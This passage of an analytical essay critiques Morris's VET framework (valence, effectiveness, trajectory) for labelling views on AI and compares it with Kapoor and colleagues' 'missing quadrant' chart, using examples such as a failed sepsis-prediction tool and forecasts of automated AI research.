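Morris designed VET to help the public judge claims about AI. The letters stand for valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast the technology, its adoption and its effects on society are progressing). She uses these dimensions to describe four common attitudes.

| Label | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
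| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

The distinction between adoption and technical progress is useful because many readers of Narayanan and Kapoor missed it, but Morris doesn't always keep to it herself. As evidence that AI's *impact* is growing faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, she cites new mathematical results and a model that Anthropic withheld because it found so many security flaws. These are mainly evidence of ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor never expected to stop improving. Her evidence of layoffs at software companies and less hiring for junior programming jobs bears much more directly on their prediction.

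None of the three dimensions covers whether something is possible or whether people ought to build it. Valence is closest to the moral question, but Morris uses it for expected effects, attitudes to capitalism and privacy, and the motives some people ascribe to AI. Someone can think superintelligence would be wonderful and still want to forbid it until it is safe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to give up AGI as a goal, whatever its valence.

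The label "denial" combines the most claims. Morris defines it as the view that AI is not and "can never be" intelligent in the way people are, and therefore cannot work as its developers promise. This ties a claim about impossibility to one about performance, although Searle accepted the first while allowing that a machine might perform perfectly. The label also covers the forecast that progress will be slow and the normative view that people should not adopt AI. Morris gives Marcus as an example, and correctly explains that he objects to one technical approach, while Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object to the idea that any computer could be intelligent. But he doesn't fit her definition, and a reader who remembers only the label will wrongly think he shares Bender and Hanna's objection.

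Bender doesn't fit it neatly either. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, recommend products and supposedly spot criminals from photographs. Grouping them suggests that one technology can do all of this. Her argument is about the term, so it would hold even if every program worked perfectly. Morris replies that "artificial intelligence" is now just a term of art, so the name makes little practical difference. That may be true for engineers, but a hospital manager who has read about protein folding could well expect too much from a chatbot.

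"Doom" has a similar problem. Morris's definition includes a rapid trajectory, but her main example is Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that nobody knows when superintelligence will come. She also puts the extinction statement under "Doom", though she says that some of its signatories may not have expected anything soon. Altman and Amodei signed it, and she cites their essays as examples of "Hype". Hinton also appears under both labels. One person can think both that AI may cure diseases and that it may kill everyone, so the labels describe pieces of writing better than they describe what a person believes.

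### Can AI be both ineffective and harmful?

Morris notes that two arguments common in "Denial" "appear to be in conflict with each other". Critics say that AI doesn't work, and they also say that people may adopt it too quickly and do harm with it.

The conflict disappears once use is separated from quality. For harm that comes from mistakes,

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake.

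Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients with some disease, and hospitals instead use a program to diagnose 100,000 of these patients. If the program is wrong 20% of the time, it adds 10,000 mistakes. If it is wrong 2% of the time, it prevents 8,000. Morris is right that critics should compare AI with people rather than with perfection, but even by that comparison a weak program is dangerous, and it does more harm than a better program used the same amount.

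Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The AI Futures Project quotes their account.

Someone who thinks AI is ineffective does need to explain why people would adopt it. One explanation, suggested by the sepsis tool, is that buyers saw good test results and found out about the failures later. Another is that the buyer saves money while other people are worse off. A company that replaces its telephone staff with a poor chatbot may profit even though its customers wait longer and its staff lose their jobs. Morris herself mentions a version of this when she describes critics who fear that workers will lose their jobs to systems that do the work worse.

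Some claims about AI do contradict each other. A critic can't consistently say that AI is useless at programming and that it will help criminals write excellent malicious software, because that harm depends on the AI programming well. Nor can a critic call language models incapable of anything useful but fear that they will soon outwit humanity, unless the critic expects them to change a great deal first. Whether such claims conflict depends on whether the predicted harm comes from the machine's failures or its successes. Most of the harms that Morris lists under "Denial", such as biased decisions about policing, hiring and social services, come from failures.

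### The missing quadrant

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinions on a chart with two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organizations, that stand between a new ability and its effects.

People who take only AI's power seriously are "technological determinists", who think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, together with some of the industry's strongest critics. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and institutions as "fixed points" and want technology to fit around them. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously, where Kapoor and colleagues place STABL, the research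 organization their article announces.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the positions with medicine. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. An opponent answers that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than finding drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this answer but also want to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

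VET gives opposite labels to Yudkowsky and a chief executive who promises utopia, although they largely agree about how powerful AI will become. The chart shows this agreement by putting them together. However, it leaves out their disagreement about whether anyone should build such AI, while VET at least records that one of them is pleased about the prospect.

The corner for people who defend existing institutions has the opposite fault, because it mixes a forecast that institutions will slow AI down with a normative claim that they ought to. A nurses' union might fight an AI system because it expects the system to transform nursing. Its members take AI's power seriously, so they belong in the missing quadrant as the axes are worded, although Kapoor and colleagues would probably disagree with most of what the union wants. This happens because "taking seriously" can mean believing that something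 is true, thinking that it matters, or acting on it.

Marcus has no clear place on the chart either. He doubts what present systems can do but thinks later ones could transform society, and the axis doesn't distinguish between the two. The chart also doesn't show that two of the authors on it call superintelligence incoherent or impossible.

The article is more helpful where it makes a checkable claim. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with easily verified answers and its results on open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. They published this on November 10, 2026, the same day Lifland and colleagues predicted that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. If reviewers are still rejecting the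 papers at the end of 2027, the forecast will look wrong, unless someone has paused AI research by then.
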